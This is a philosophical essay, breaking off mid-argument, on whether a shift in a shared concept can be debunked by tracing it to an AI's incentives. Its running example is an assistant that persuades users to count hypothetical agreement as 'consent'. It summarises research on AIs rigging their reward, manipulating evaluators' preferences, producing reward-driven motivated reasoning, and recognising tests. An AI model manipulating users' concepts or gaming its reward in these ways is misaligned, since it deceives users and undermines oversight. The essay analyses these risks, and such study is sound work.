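# Debunking Concept Changes by Tracing Them to an AI's Incentives

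## What is a genealogical debunking argument?

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how people came to hold a belief or use a concept. A debunking argument uses that origin to discredit the belief or concept. Such arguments are at least as old as Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher before Socrates, who remarked that if horses had hands, they would paint gods that looked like horses. His point was that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human. Nietzsche later traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak towards the strong, and since the 2000s several philosophers have argued that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs are true. Amia Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, sees little in these evolutionary arguments that was not already in Xenophanes.

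Conversational AI systems add a possible cause that philosophers in this tradition had not considered. Such a system can talk with a very large number of people, and what a word applies to depends on how people talk. If someone can trace a change in a shared concept to what an AI system stood to gain from it, does that origin discredit the change? In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad (2024) applied debunking arguments to the related problem of giving AI systems appropriate values, and noted that nobody writing on that problem had discussed such arguments. But the beliefs at risk in their paper are human ones with an evolutionary cause, whereas here the suspected cause is the AI.

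### The pill and the two premises

The best-known illustration comes from Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). In his example, you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this, and that another pill makes people believe he won. Neil Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes Joyce as saying that the discovery does not show your belief to be false, but is enough to put it "on the dubious list". What you learned about the pill has no bearing on what happened in the battle, and the example is useful partly because the belief is in fact true.

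Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave this reasoning a two-premise form that later writers, Sinclair and Dale and Saad among them, have taken over. With S for a person, p for what the person believes and X for a cause, it runs:

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

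To support the argument, the causal premise must show that an off-track cause explains the belief in a way that rules out any other process that would have tracked the truth. Finding an off-track cause is not enough, because the full causal story of any belief includes some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane's example is Einstein, who might never have taken up physics, and so never have come to believe the theory of relativity, if he had had more musical talent. His limited musical talent therefore helps explain why he held the belief, but it doesn't undermine it.

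A debunking argument also has to explain why the person *still* holds the belief. Kahane discusses a speculation that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonizing skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the speculation is right, the disease may have driven Marx to look for good reasons for his view, and he may have found some and held the view because of them from then on. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, and in that case the causal premise fails. If the same motive also shaped the reasons Marx offered, they would be post hoc rationalization, and the premise would still hold.

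The off-track process in the epistemic premise need not be random. Forming a belief by flipping a coin is off track, but so is the thinking of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite if he did that instead. Kahane holds that most off-track influences are far from random, and that motivated thinking like the mother's is one large class of them. Philosophers disagree about how to test whether a process is off track. For example, some ask whether it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false, while others ask whether it could easily have produced false beliefs.

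Sinclair, following Joyce, separates "truth debunking", which concludes that beliefs are false, from "justification debunking", which concludes only that people are not justified in holding them. Kahane's form is justification debunking, and he calls such arguments purely negative. If you are not justified in believing p, it does not follow that you would be justified in believing the opposite, and sometimes a debunking explanation is available for both sides of a dispute.

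Even if a debunking argument succeeds, p might still be justified on other grounds. The person who took the Waterloo pill, for example, can check a history book. In ethics, other grounds are often harder to find, because reasons run out at some point and people fall back on intuition. Kahane's example is the belief that pain is intrinsically bad. It is hard to see what further principle could support that belief, so debunking the intuition behind it might leave it without any justification.

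### Undercutting defeaters

The news about the pill is what epistemologists call a defeater, which is new information that takes away a person's justification for believing something. John Pollock distinguished defeaters that rebut from defeaters that undercut, and Christoph Kelp gives an example of each in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. In the first, a detective concludes from fingerprints and DNA that a suspect is guilty, then learns that the suspect has an ironclad alibi. The alibi is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the detective's belief is false. In the second, you believe a surface is red because it looks red, then someone tells you that a red light is shining on it, so it would look red to you even if it were white. The information about the light is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for your belief without showing that the belief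 is false.

The pill undercuts a belief in the same way the red light does. Undercutting can also be partial, reducing a belief's justification without removing it, and it can be undone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of widgets that look blue on an assembly line lit by a blue light. Learning about the light undercuts your belief that they are blue. If you then take one out of the light and it still looks blue, you regain your justification, even though what you learned about the light was correct. Someone who took the pill can likewise regain justification by checking Waterloo in a history book.

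A defeater can also be misleading. Kelp considers a version of the surface case in which the remark about the red light is a lie. Like most epistemologists, Kelp holds that you still lose your justification. If that is right, a false genealogy that people have good reason to believe can remove their justification just as a true one can, at least until somebody corrects it. This is a reason to take some care with causal stories. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences propose a surprising hypothesis about the source of a view, then treat the hypothesis as established and the view as discredited.

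### The genetic fallacy

Critics often object that such reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, a term Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined in 1934. Srinivasan describes the fallacy as supposing that a belief's origin in general entails its truth or falsity. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Kevin Klement (2002) imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to infer that her position is wrong, and just as fallacious to infer that it was right if she had taken it at a cost to her campaign funds.

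Klement also explains why we can't infer that a belief is false from its unreliable origin. Learning that a belief came from an unreliable process usually means learning that the process was haphazard, and a haphazard process is about as likely to produce a true belief as a false one. A magic eight-ball, for example, answers about half of yes-or-no questions correctly. The inference would require an *anti-reliable* process, which produces false beliefs far more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

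Justification debunking does not make that inference, so the objection does not apply to it. But a debunker can still go wrong by overlooking other support for the belief. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2021) gives a good example. Researchers in Nazi Germany found that smoking harms bystanders. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry pointed out that such bans had started in Nazi Germany. This was accurate, but it did not weaken the case for a ban, because by then there was overwhelming evidence of harm that did not come from the Nazis. Such evidence is an independent reason, meaning that its force does not depend on the process under suspicion.

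### Words, concepts, beliefs and revision claims

The smoking case also illustrates the difference between a word, a concept and a belief, which people confuse when they talk about where an idea came from. *Passivrauchen* is a German word for the concept of passive smoking, which English speakers have without using that word. The belief that passive smoking harms people uses the concept to make a claim that is true or false, but the concept alone is neither. In *Debunking Concepts*, Matthieu Queloz (2023) holds that questions of truth, justification and knowledge arise only once concepts combine into something with the form of a proposition. He also argues that one can debunk a concept without debunking any particular belief, and a belief without debunking the concepts in it.

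Joyce's second version of the pill makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, and random features of their surroundings determine which ones. Queloz reads this as a pill that gives people the *concept* of Napoleon, but he finds that Joyce's argument still depends on a belief, namely that Napoleon existed.

A concept change is a shift in what a community counts as falling under a word, or in what it infers from applying the word, even if the word stays the same. Such changes can happen without anybody proposing them, but sometimes people make a revision claim, the claim that the community *ought* to adopt the change. People can believe a revision claim on good or bad grounds, unlike a concept, so Kahane's two premises apply to it as they would to any other belief.

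Other genealogies, called vindicatory, have the opposite effect and give their audience more reason to keep the belief or concept they explain. Srinivasan, who takes the term from Bernard Williams, mentions Locke's and Hobbes's accounts of how the state emerged, which they offered to justify the political arrangements they favoured.

### An invented example: consent

In an invented case, a company deploys an AI assistant that may act for its users only with their "consent". The designers do not define the word but leave its meaning to ordinary usage. A goal stated in such a word is a deferentially defined goal.

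Suppose the assistant could do 100 tasks. Users agree to 60 when asked. They would probably have agreed to 30 more if asked, and they would refuse the remaining 10. In the sense in which people first use the word "consent", the assistant has consent for 60 tasks.

In millions of conversations, the assistant then argues that consent includes what a person would have agreed to if asked. It reasons that constant requests make people click without reading, so their clicks are a poor guide to what they want. If people start using the word this way, 90 tasks count as having consent instead of 60, even though the extra 30 tasks are the same as before and no user has said yes to any of them.

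The argument has merit, since people often accept cookie settings without reading them. But the assistant also gains if people accept the argument. Here, "an AI's incentive" means a feature of its goal or training that makes an outcome score better for it, whether or not the AI plans for that outcome. The assistant would have such an incentive if, for example, its training rewarded finished tasks and the wider reading of "consent" let it finish more of them.

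Suppose these conversations convince a user of the revision claim, that people ought to count hypothetical agreement as consent. A debunker's causal premise would be that she believes this because the assistant kept arguing for it, and that the assistant kept arguing for it because the wider reading lets more tasks count. The epistemic premise is that a process favouring whatever lets more tasks count would have favoured this argument whether or not the revision was a good idea. If both premises hold, she has an undercutting defeater, and her belief is unjustified unless she has other grounds for it. It could still be true that people should talk the way the assistant recommends, and the debunking argument doesn't support the narrow reading. If a firm that sells consent pop-ups had paid for essays defending the narrow reading, people who believed it only because of those essays would face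 the same problem.

She may well have other evidence. Perhaps she remembers approving requests for a week without reading any of them, which is a reason to distrust clicks whatever the assistant's incentive was. It is less clear how far that memory supports the revision claim, since unread requests could equally be a reason to send fewer and plainer ones.

It matters that the debunker targets the revision claim. Once usage has shifted, someone who believes that the assistant had consent for 90 tasks is correct by the new usage, so objecting that her belief is off track has little force. Dale and Saad similarly say that debunking arguments against facts of etiquette are non-starters, because people's attitudes determine those facts, and different attitudes would have made different rules correct. What "consent" covers seems to be determined in much the same way. Whether people *ought* to have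 let it cover the extra 30 tasks is a different question, and on most views, the fact that they did so does not settle it.

Someone who thinks that this "ought" is also a matter of people's attitudes will be harder to persuade. Kahane holds that debunking arguments about values work only against those who believe in evaluative facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Sinclair requires only that judgements of the relevant kind can be justified or unjustified. This weaker requirement seems more plausible here, and it allows the debunker to at least begin challenging the revision claim.

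However, the causal premise is still only a supposition. The difference between 60 and 90 shows that the assistant had something to gain, but not that this gain explains why people changed their usage. They might have adopted the wider reading on their own because they were tired of being asked.

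## How could a concept change be traced to an AI's incentives?

The causal premise is that the AI's incentives shaped its arguments and that those arguments changed how people use the concept. Either claim can be true without the other. An AI might argue for an interpretation because it stands to gain, but persuade nobody. Or it might persuade millions of people to adopt an interpretation it would have recommended even with nothing to gain.

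### A score that depends on a word

Write $S(w, m)$ for an AI's score, where $w$ is the state of the world and $m$ is what the word in its goal means at the time of scoring. If the world goes from $w_0$ to $w_1$ and the meaning goes from $m_0$ to $m_1$, the gain in score splits into two parts:

$$S(w_1, m_1) - S(w_0, m_0) = [S(w_1, m_0) - S(w_0, m_0)] + [S(w_1, m_1) - S(w_1, m_0)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from changing the world, judged by the old meaning, and the second is the gain from the change in meaning alone. An assistant that needs "consent" can get its 30 extra tasks by asking users and getting their agreement, or by shifting the word's meaning until agreement is no longer required. If its goal is deferentially defined, usage determines $m$, and an AI that takes part in enough conversations can affect usage. Roughly, it has an incentive to change the concept if the gain in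 the second bracket outweighs the effort of persuading people.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a more general version of this problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it gets 10 points, compared with only 1 for medicine.

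Suppose the parents agree, though the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the probability of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations must come entirely from what the history reveals about the environment $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

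Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks the mother. This process is *riggable*, because the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its actions. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same under every policy.

A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with a reward for a white win is one half either way. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

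An agent will even accept a penalty to rig its goal. If asking the mother loses a point under either career, the child still asks her, because it then gets 9 points instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. Judged by either career alone, asking her is a mistake. An agent can also gain by not asking. In a simulation where both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them, stayed undecided between the two goals and took the banker's money. By the agent's own calculation this was worth 4.9 points, but under the correct reward function it was worth -0.1. An assistant could do something similar by never finding out what its users mean by "consent".

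A deferentially defined goal fits this framework fairly well. Each possible meaning of the word gives a different reward function, and the community's usage corresponds to the parent. If the AI can tell which conversations would lead to the more generous meaning, the process is riggable. Speakers modify the meanings of their words all the time, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

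One proposed remedy is to tie the reward to what would have happened without the agent. An agent that aims to maximise whatever reward somebody *will* write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If it aims instead to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For a word, the equivalent of that reward is the meaning the word would have had without the AI. This would work if someone could find out that meaning, but doing so gets harder as the AI takes part in more conversations.

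### When the people doing the scoring change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later considered people whose standards change while an AI acts on them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they gave each person a cognitive state $\theta$ that determines how the person evaluates the AI's actions. This state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it could presumably also include what the person counts as consent. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and a person may evaluate the same action differently in different states.

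Under one definition, a policy influences a person's reward function if the function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under the objective has this effect. The definition doesn't require the AI to plan anything, and it covers good teaching as well as manipulation.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which loses the AI 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives every later exposure 100 points. If the AI maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations as he makes them, converting him is optimal whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an influence that nobody can reverse. If the long-run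 average reward after the influence is higher than the best the AI could get without it, an AI with a long enough horizon has an incentive to exert it, because the extra reward eventually outweighs the one-off loss. For example, if widening a word's meaning takes effort worth 600 points and then brings in 30 extra points a day, the AI is ahead after 20 days. Real words can shift back, which makes widening them riskier than in the theorem.

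Several researchers had proposed keeping AIs short-sighted to remove their incentives to influence people, but others had found such incentives even in AIs that plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that each group was right about a different kind of influence. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion and makes persuasion less worthwhile when it requires giving up reward, but it also leads the AI to ignore later losses. For instance, clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a far-sighted recommender would avoid it.

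They then compare eight objectives and find a fault with each. Scoring by the person's final standards leaves the AI free to change those standards, and they think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. Scoring by the initial standards can lock people into views they would have outgrown, and it doesn't remove the AI's incentive to influence them. For example, if a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one, an AI that serves his initial ambition will turn him into someone who dislikes the result. The most cautious objective permits only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and sometimes inaction is the only one.

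Scoring by a word's old meaning has a similar problem. An assistant that needs an explicit yes might still argue for a wider notion of consent, because users who accept the argument say yes more readily. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the story of Bob can be retold with the same mathematics so that the influence looks desirable. An incentive for influence is therefore not enough to show that the influence is objectionable, and it isn't evidence that an AI has acted on the incentive.

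### Four causes of the same argument

An AI that has an incentive to widen a word, and does argue for widening it, may be doing so for some other reason. At least four causes could be at work:

- *Planning.* The AI works out that a wider meaning would raise its score, and argues for it on that account.
- *Trained advocacy.* During training, answers that argued for the wider meaning tended to score better, so training made them more common. The AI need not have any idea that the wider meaning pays.
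- *The developer's interests.* A company profits from the wider meaning and gets the AI to promote it, for example through written instructions or selected training examples.
- *Side effects of heavy use.* The AI picked up the wider meaning from the text it learned from, and people pick it up from the AI because they talk to it so much. The AI would favour that meaning whether or not anyone gained from it.

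A concept change can be traced to the AI's own incentives only if it came from the AI's planning or from advocacy the AI was trained to do. If the developer's interests caused the change, a debunker may still have a good argument, but it is about the company. If the change was a side effect, the only objection to its origin is that people copied the AI without thinking.

Trained advocacy and the developer's interests are easy to confuse, because developers choose what training rewards. Suppose a company rewards finished tasks because they sell subscriptions, and nobody there has thought about the word "consent". If the assistant learns to argue for a wide reading of the word, this is trained advocacy, even though the company chose the reward for profit. If the company had instead told the assistant to describe consent broadly, the change would come from the developer's interests, and the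 assistant would probably have defended a narrow reading just as readily on request.

Trained advocacy also doesn't require the AI to care about the language as a whole. An assistant that is scored at the end of each conversation gains nothing from how English is used next year. But it may gain if the user it is talking to accepts the wider reading, and millions of such changes could add up to a public change that no AI was aiming for.

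### Does reasoning follow reward?

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) provides some evidence that training can produce arguments of this sort. Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For each question, they sampled 16 answers and trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring one and avoid the lowest-scoring one. They repeated the whole process ten times.

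Howe and Carroll trained five copies of a model. They used 288 questions about choosing between a safe option and a gamble to train one copy to recommend gambles and another to recommend safety. They trained two more in opposite directions on 299 questions about choosing between a reward now and a larger one later. The fifth learned to comply with harmful requests. Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to the behavior that training had rewarded, and had it reason through the principles before answering.

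As training went on, all five copies followed their constitutions less. They also produced more motivated reasoning, which Howe and Carroll define as reasoning towards an outcome the reasoner already wants by playing up the reasons for it and playing down those against. In one case, a model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated each piece of reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 27 and were within one point in 46.

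When Howe and Carroll reversed the reward between paired runs, the recommendation reversed too, and each copy gave reasons for the option its training had favoured. They also reversed the constitution, but it opposed the reward in each run, so it can't explain why the recommendations went the way they did.

This is evidence that reward can determine which side a model argues for, at least in a small model that researchers deliberately put in conflict with its instructions. It isn't evidence of planning, since the models could have learned a habit of defending certain answers without representing any reward. The main prompt also asked the model to state the answer it believed correct and then go through the principles, which may have encouraged rationalization. Howe and Carroll tried a more direct prompt and usually still found an increase, though a less smooth one. The models also only chose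 between options under given principles. None of them proposed a new meaning for a public word, and there was no public to adopt one. Their reasoning did sometimes persuade another small model, which approved answers that it rejected when it couldn't see the reasoning. Experiments in which AIs try to change people's minds are closer to this case, but they concern the second link of the causal premise more than the first.

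### Is AI changing how people speak?

There is plenty of evidence about the second link for vocabulary, but little for concepts. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and these words became much more common in scientific writing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But a scientist who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT has not necessarily changed how they speak. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore looks at unscripted conversation. It compares podcast episodes from before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mainly about science and technology.

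Of 34 words associated with AI, 20 occurred in the podcasts. Fourteen of them became more common (5 by a statistically significant amount) and 6 became less common (2 significantly). The weighted average of the logarithmic changes was 0.210, a rise of about 23%. For a baseline of 87 synonyms, it was 0.033, or about 3%, which was not significant. "Surpass" rose from 1.47 to 3.53 uses per million words. "Delve", the best-known example, rose from 2.93 to 4.30, but this was not significant on its own, and "crucial" fell by about a quarter.

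Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway. The choice of podcasts might also have contributed. "Align" is one of the words that rose significantly, and technology shows may have spent more time on AI alignment after 2022. *Lex Fridman*, the largest show in the sample, supplied 2.25 million words to the earlier period and 3.61 million to the later one.

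Even if AI did cause the rise, it is a change in how often people use certain words. People who say "surpass" more often can still mean the same thing by it. The AI also had no obvious incentive to spread these words. Some researchers suspect that chatbots overuse them because human raters preferred answers containing them. If so, training rewarded the model for using the words but not for getting podcast hosts to use them, and their spread into speech would be a side effect. Similarly, rewarding an AI for using "consent" broadly doesn't reward it for getting other people to do so.

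Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, offer a framework for asking when such effects would amount to a change in meaning. In the process they call recursive semantic normalization, an AI generates a formulation, people or institutions take it up and keep it, and it becomes part of the language that they and perhaps later AIs draw on. Generating text is not enough, since people may ignore it or use it once and forget it. The change attributable to machines is the difference between the language people use and the language they would have used without taking up any machine-generated material. Armstrong and colleagues use much the same counterfactual baseline to protect a reward function from tampering, and Carroll and colleagues use it to define influence.

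The framework also suggests why a modest AI influence could matter. When many people invent new ways of speaking independently, their innovations partly cancel out, but choosing from suggestions by the same few models pushes the language in one direction. Institutions can then make the change last. For example, a phrase that a teacher takes from a chatbot may end up in a marking scheme, and students then lose marks for departing from it. Liapis and Panagopoulos present this as a hypothetical example and don't claim that it has happened.

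People may also resist an AI's influence on their language. The word "delve" became less common in scientific preprint abstracts after its association with ChatGPT became well known, possibly because authors edited it out. People might react similarly if an AI conspicuously campaigned to redefine a word.

Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the evidence that machine-generated language changes people's language and thinking by how deep the change goes. The evidence is substantial for word frequency, and includes a 2026 preprint by Yakura and colleagues in which brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. It is emerging for stock phrases and the structure of texts. For framings and arguments, it comes from experiments that mostly last a single session. For concepts, meaning the distinctions people draw and the inferences they accept, they write "None yet; hypothesis". That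 covers conceptual change due to machine-generated language for any reason, including side effects. So on their account, there was no documented public concept change caused by an AI's incentives as of November 2026.

In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) instead suggest that AI is loosening the criteria by which people apply concepts such as mind, person, evidence and consent. Chatbots lead people to use words like "believes" and "remembers" but lack many of the features that used to justify those words. According to Pollak and colleagues, this can affect even people who have never used AI, because they hear about it in the news, in advertising and from their families. If they later talk to a chatbot, the conversation might affect them more because their assumptions are already less firm.

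Pollak and colleagues present this as a set of hypotheses and do not measure any change in a concept. If they are right, the debunker's task is harder, because a community might revise "consent" simply because the old criteria don't fit software that acts for people all day, whichever reading a particular assistant's incentives favor. They also note that it can be hard to tell whether a concept has changed, the things it refers to have changed, or people have started applying it by different criteria. The debunker needs to know which of these happened before looking for its cause.

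### Signs that an interest is driving a definition

People often leave more evidence than AIs do about why they favour a definition. For lawyers and lobbyists, this can include drafts, citations and records of payment. Matthew Shields (2021) argues in *Conceptual Domination* that philosophers have neglected this evidence because they assume that anyone who proposes a view of a concept is trying to find the correct or best one. Sometimes people instead use the authority of institutions to impose a view because it serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or obstruct it. Shields calls this conceptual domination.

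One of his two cases is the "torture memos", which lawyers in the US Department of Justice wrote in the early 2000s. US policy prohibited torture. In an August 2002 memo, Jay Bybee, then an assistant attorney general, wrote that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Under that definition, interrogators could use many practices that most people consider torture, including waterboarding. The legal scholar David Luban testified to Congress that the memos looked "reverse engineered" to approve these practices. The Bybee memo did not cite *United States v. Lee*, in which the court treated waterboarding as torture. Luban said any lawyer could have found the case in seconds by searching for "water torture".

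The other case is the Anti-Pyramid Promotional Scheme Act, a bill that members of Congress proposed in 2017. In a pyramid scheme, participants can make money only by recruiting others, who must recruit others in turn, until the supply of recruits runs out. Consumer advocates say that many multi-level marketing companies, whose sellers earn money from sales and from recruiting other sellers, work the same way. US courts have treated a lack of sales outside a company's own network as an important sign of fraud. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as a plan that pays people for recruiting rather than primarily for sales to "ultimate users". But it counted anyone who uses the product as an ultimate user, including the company's own sellers, so a company with no other customers would have been legal. Industry lobbyists had helped write the bill.

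Both cases resemble an AI that raises its score by changing the meaning of a word. A rule restricts some activity, and people with an interest in the activity change what the rule's key word covers, without changing the rule or the activity.

 Shields draws four signs of conceptual domination from these cases. The list is clearest in a later paper, *Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories* (2023), which puts them as questions about the speakers:

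- Is their inquiry markedly deficient?
- Do they use institutional authority to settle the dispute?
- Are they unwilling to defend their view to relevant experts?
- Do they fail to be open about the interests that may be informing it?

The evidence on the pyramid-scheme bill is mixed. Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, and Anne Coughlan, a marketing professor, defended it in opinion pieces. Blackburn did not mention donations from the industry, and Coughlan did not mention that one of the companies had paid for one of her earlier papers. But the president of the industry's lobbying group approached investigative reporters and answered their challenges at length. Shields still considers the bill a clear case of domination, but holds that no sign is decisive, because sincere people can reason badly and a clever dominator will try to look like an inquirer. For example, a manager might hold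 regular meetings to hear employees' ideas and never act on any of them.

Bybee has said that he gave his honest view of the law. Shields replies that even a sincere denial doesn't settle the matter, because people are often wrong about their own motives. His later paper adds that domination need not be intentional, which makes the idea easier to extend to an AI, since an AI may have no intentions of the relevant kind. Asking an AI why it favours a definition would not settle much either.

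Some of these signs apply to AIs better than others. Deficient inquiry is still worth looking for, and Howe and Carroll's automated judge did roughly that by checking for logical jumps and vague statements. Unwillingness to face experts is less useful, since a chatbot will usually debate anyone for as long as they like, and may give the next user the same argument however the debate went. An AI may also be unable to disclose what its training rewarded, so openness about interests would have to come from its developer. Institutional authority also mostly belongs to the developer, or to whoever builds the AI's interpretation of a word into a form or a policy.

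Another difficulty is that incentives to favor one definition over another are common. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem*, a paper about why attempts to improve concepts meet resistance, describes material, social and moral incentives to fight over concepts. Mississippi passed a law barring makers of plant-based food from using words like "burger". Its supporters said it would prevent confusion among consumers, while makers of plant-based food said its real purpose was to protect livestock farmers. Both industries stood to gain or lose money. In the dispute over "torture", some people wanted more power for interrogators and others opposed waterboarding on moral grounds, so both sides had incentives there too. If nearly everyone in a dispute has an incentive, finding one is weak evidence about what caused anybody's view.

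The same paper notes that people can gain from a conceptual dispute whoever wins it. When someone calls Scandinavian countries socialist, an opponent may insist that this isn't "real" socialism, mainly to impress political allies. An AI scored on how long users keep talking could likewise gain from arguing about a word, even if it gained nothing from either meaning. The paper advises changing what people gain from such disputes so that they have less reason to start them. A developer can directly change what an AI is rewarded for, which also makes an experiment possible.

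### The incentive-swap test

A developer can retrain an AI under different incentives, whereas nobody can redo the Bush administration's legal work with lawyers whose clients had no interest in waterboarding. In an incentive-swap test, researchers would take a copy of the AI from before the relevant training and train several versions of it. In one version, a wider reading of the word raises the score, as it did in the original training. In another, the wider reading makes no difference to the score, and in a third, a narrower reading raises it. Everything else stays the same, including the developer's instructions. The researchers then put all the versions through the same conversations, and raters who don't know which version they are reading record which meaning it argues for. Since training is partly random, each version needs several training runs.

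Reversing the payoff can show that a payoff is able to control what the AI argues for, but removing it shows how much of the AI's advocacy the original payoff explains. Suppose the AI argues for the wider reading in 80 of 100 conversations with the original payoff, and in 20 with the payoff reversed. If it still argues for the wider reading in 78 with the payoff removed, the original payoff explains almost none of its advocacy. If removal lowers the figure to 30, the payoff explains most of it. Howe and Carroll's paired runs reversed the reward, so they are a precedent only for the reversal half of the test.

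In the notation above, removing the payoff means scoring the AI by the old meaning throughout, which sets the second bracket to zero. This is better than dropping the reward for finished tasks, which would change much of the AI's other behavior. But a wider reading of the concept might still help the AI indirectly, for example by making users more likely to say yes.

Two further changes would help to separate the four causes. Researchers could tell the original AI, without retraining it, that its score no longer depends on the word. They could also remove the developer's instructions. The causes would then predict different results:

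| Main cause of the advocacy | AI is told the payoff is gone | Retraining without the payoff | Developer's instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Trained advocacy | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Developer's interests, through instructions | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Side effects of heavy use | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Real results would be less clear-cut than these predictions. A planning AI might not believe what the researchers tell it, or might recognise the test and argue differently while it lasts. A developer can also influence the AI through the choice of training examples. Removing the instructions would then change nothing, and the result would look like a side effect. Several causes could operate together. The test would also miss an AI that gains from the dispute itself, unless researchers removed that gain too.

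Retraining an AI without the incentive can also mislead researchers if they do it too late. Suppose an AI has been promoting a wider meaning for two years, and its arguments are now all over the internet. A new version trained on recent text without the incentive may still favour the wider meaning, because it learned from text that the earlier version influenced. The incentive would look irrelevant even though it started the process. Researchers would need to train on text from before the AI's release, which becomes less practical as that text gets older.

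Even a perfect result would establish only the first link, from the payoff to the AI's arguments. To establish the second, from those arguments to how people use the word, researchers need to know how people would have used it otherwise. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest comparing communities that adopt AI at different times or rates. Combined with the swap test, this could in principle isolate the effect of the incentive. Suppose 20% of people in three similar communities use the wider meaning at the start. A year later, the figure is 40% in a community without the assistant, 45% in one with the assistant but the payoff removed, and 60% in one with the original assistant. Then 20 percentage points of the change in the last community would have happened anyway, 5 came from having an assistant, and 15 came from the incentive.

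An experiment like this would be hard to carry out. People in different communities talk to each other, so the groups would not stay separate. The experiment would also expose a community for a year to an assistant that researchers suspect of distorting the community's language. Short trials with volunteers would be easier to justify, but they might not reveal whether a new usage lasts. In most cases only the developer could do the retraining, and the developer may have reasons to prefer one result.

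## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

Suppose the causal premise is true, and a user believes the revision claim about consent because of what the assistant gains from it. A debunker still has to defend the epistemic premise, that such a process is off track. Srinivasan uses "alethic indifference" for causes that we have no independent reason to expect to produce true beliefs on a subject. The assistant's gain looks like a clear example. But philosophers disagree about why such indifference would undermine a belief's justification, and the user's belief passes some of the tests they propose.

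### Three tests

Debunkers usually appeal to one of three conditions:

- *Sensitivity.* If the claim were false, the person would not believe it. A truth-insensitive process would have produced the belief anyway.
- *Safety.* The person could not easily have formed a false belief on the matter. An unsafe process could easily have produced false beliefs, even if this one is true.
- *Explanation.* The truth of the claim helps to explain why the person believes it.

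The first two conditions only make sense relative to a method of forming beliefs. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) recall Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is healthy. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was healthy. But looking at him is a good way to find out, so the relevant question is what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had still formed her belief by looking at him.

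Described most simply, the user's method is to listen to the assistant. If the revision had been a bad idea, the assistant would still have stood to gain 30 tasks and would still have argued for it, and the user would probably still have been convinced. So her belief seems to fail the sensitivity test.

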